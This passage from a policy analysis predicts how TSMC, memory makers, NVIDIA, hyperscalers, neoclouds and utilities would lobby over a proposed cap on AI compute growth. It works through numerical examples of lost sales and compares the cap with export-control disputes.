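TSMC, memory makers and ASML would probably let trade groups speak for them, as equipment makers did when SEMI opposed the diffusion rule, because most of these companies are foreign and NVIDIA would already be making their case in Washington. This is a moderate-confidence prediction. Memory makers are the most likely to speak for themselves, because a cap would lower both their sales and their prices. SK Hynix and Samsung might also ask the South Korean government to bring up the cap in trade talks.

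A public campaign by TSMC in its own name would count against this prediction. So would silence from SEMI, whose members include makers of chipmaking machines, since orders for those machines could fall by a larger percentage than chip sales.

#### Cloud companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google would probably disagree about a ceiling on training runs, because they have different stakes in the laboratories it would restrict. All three could rent out the freed chips for inference. It is hard to predict which side each would take. A joint campaign against the ceiling would show that they have more in common than their businesses suggest.

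They would have a clearer shared interest in how the government issued permits. They would probably oppose an auction much more strongly than free permits based on existing compute. If they opposed both equally, that would suggest they cared more about lost growth than about the value of the permits.

A cap on each firm's total compute would hurt Oracle and the neoclouds most, because they have sold far more capacity than they can yet deliver. If growth were limited to 50% a year, CoreWeave could run only a little over half of its contracted power after one year. These companies are nearly as likely as NVIDIA to oppose the cap strongly.

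If the government issued permits for contracted power instead of chips in use, CoreWeave could receive almost three times as many. It might then support the cap, because it could fill its buildings while scarcity raised its rents. Smaller neoclouds without power contracts would remain opposed. CoreWeave would support a cap based on its present fleet only if higher rents were worth more to it than its backlog implies.

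#### Electricity companies

Regulated utilities would probably avoid a public fight, as they did after the ballot measures of November 2026. But a federal cap might be less popular with voters than those measures were, and so safer to attack. The utilities would ask for the cap to be phased in gradually and for the right to recover the cost of plants already under construction. This prediction would be wrong if the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade group, campaigned openly against a cap that exempted existing contracts.

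Merchant generators depend less on state officials' approval than regulated utilities do, and they profit from power shortages, so they might speak more freely. Confidence is low that they would oppose a cap quietly. A company with many existing plants and few new projects might hardly react, because a cap on growth would not reduce current demand.

### A cap that does not yet reduce sales

If a cap allowed more growth than the chip supply could support, for example by letting compute double during a chip shortage, it would cost chipmakers nothing at first. Suppliers might even welcome it as protection against something stricter. Leicht argues that people who want fast AI progress should fear a sudden government crackdown most, and that moderate pacing might prevent one.

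Suppliers would also worry that a later government could tighten the cap by changing a single number. Suppose accepting the loose cap creates a 30% chance that the government will cut permitted growth to 50% in the second year. In the example, that cut would reduce that year's purchases from 240 units to 140, or by 42%, so the expected loss is about 12.5%. A freeze in the second year would leave only 40 replacement units, a loss of 83%. A supplier that cared only about that year's sales should accept the loose cap if refusing it would raise the chance of a freeze by more than 15 percentage points.

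Hyperscalers seem more likely than NVIDIA to accept a loose cap in order to avoid a freeze, because they could use free permits and have income from other businesses. NVIDIA would probably ask for an expiry date or a rule that Congress must approve any tightening. If the industry campaigned against even the loosest cap, that would suggest that suppliers thought the cap would probably be tightened, or that they did not believe a freeze was a real danger.

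### Applying the evidence from export disputes

Most of the evidence about how chipmakers and cloud companies respond to limits comes from export controls. During a shortage, NVIDIA can sell the chips that export controls block to other customers. It could not do this under a worldwide cap, so it would probably fight a cap harder than it has fought export controls.

A cap that applied only in the United States would fall between these cases. Suppose American owners have 75 of the world's 100 units. Without a cap, they would buy 90 and foreign buyers would buy 30. A 50% cap would cut American purchases to 52.5. Chipmakers would lose 31% of their worldwide sales, but only 15% if foreign customers were waiting to buy another 20 units.

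A domestic compute cap would give NVIDIA a new reason to demand looser export rules, because the company would want more foreign customers to replace lost American sales. Amodei wants to slow AI development and keep the export controls, which limit those foreign sales. If his plan came to include a cap, NVIDIA might oppose the combination more strongly than either policy alone.

The export disputes are a poor guide to how hyperscalers would respond to a cap. Microsoft and Amazon favoured the GAIN AI Act, which would have left them more chips, whereas a domestic cap would restrict their own growth. Their support for that bill suggests that they would bargain for a favourable allocation of permits, but it isn't evidence that they would support a cap.

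In both debates, suppliers would say that an American cap would let Chinese laboratories take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. It concludes that limits on American laboratories' compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This conclusion depends partly on China remaining short of chips, so it would weaken if NVIDIA won permission to export many more to China to make up for lost sales at home.

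A cap on domestic compute would probably also be easier to block than export controls. The Commerce Department can restrict exports under existing law, but a domestic cap would probably need an act of Congress, which opponents could block at several stages and the president could veto. Suppliers would also have more allies, because a cap would raise prices for American businesses that use AI, few of which suffered when NVIDIA lost a customer in China.

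Supporters of a domestic cap might also be better organised than supporters of export controls, which had backers in the security agencies and in Congress but little effect on most voters' lives. Local campaigns against data centres have shown that voters will organise against the industry, but those campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Many of those voters might not care about a national cap, especially if it allowed the data centre next door to stay open.
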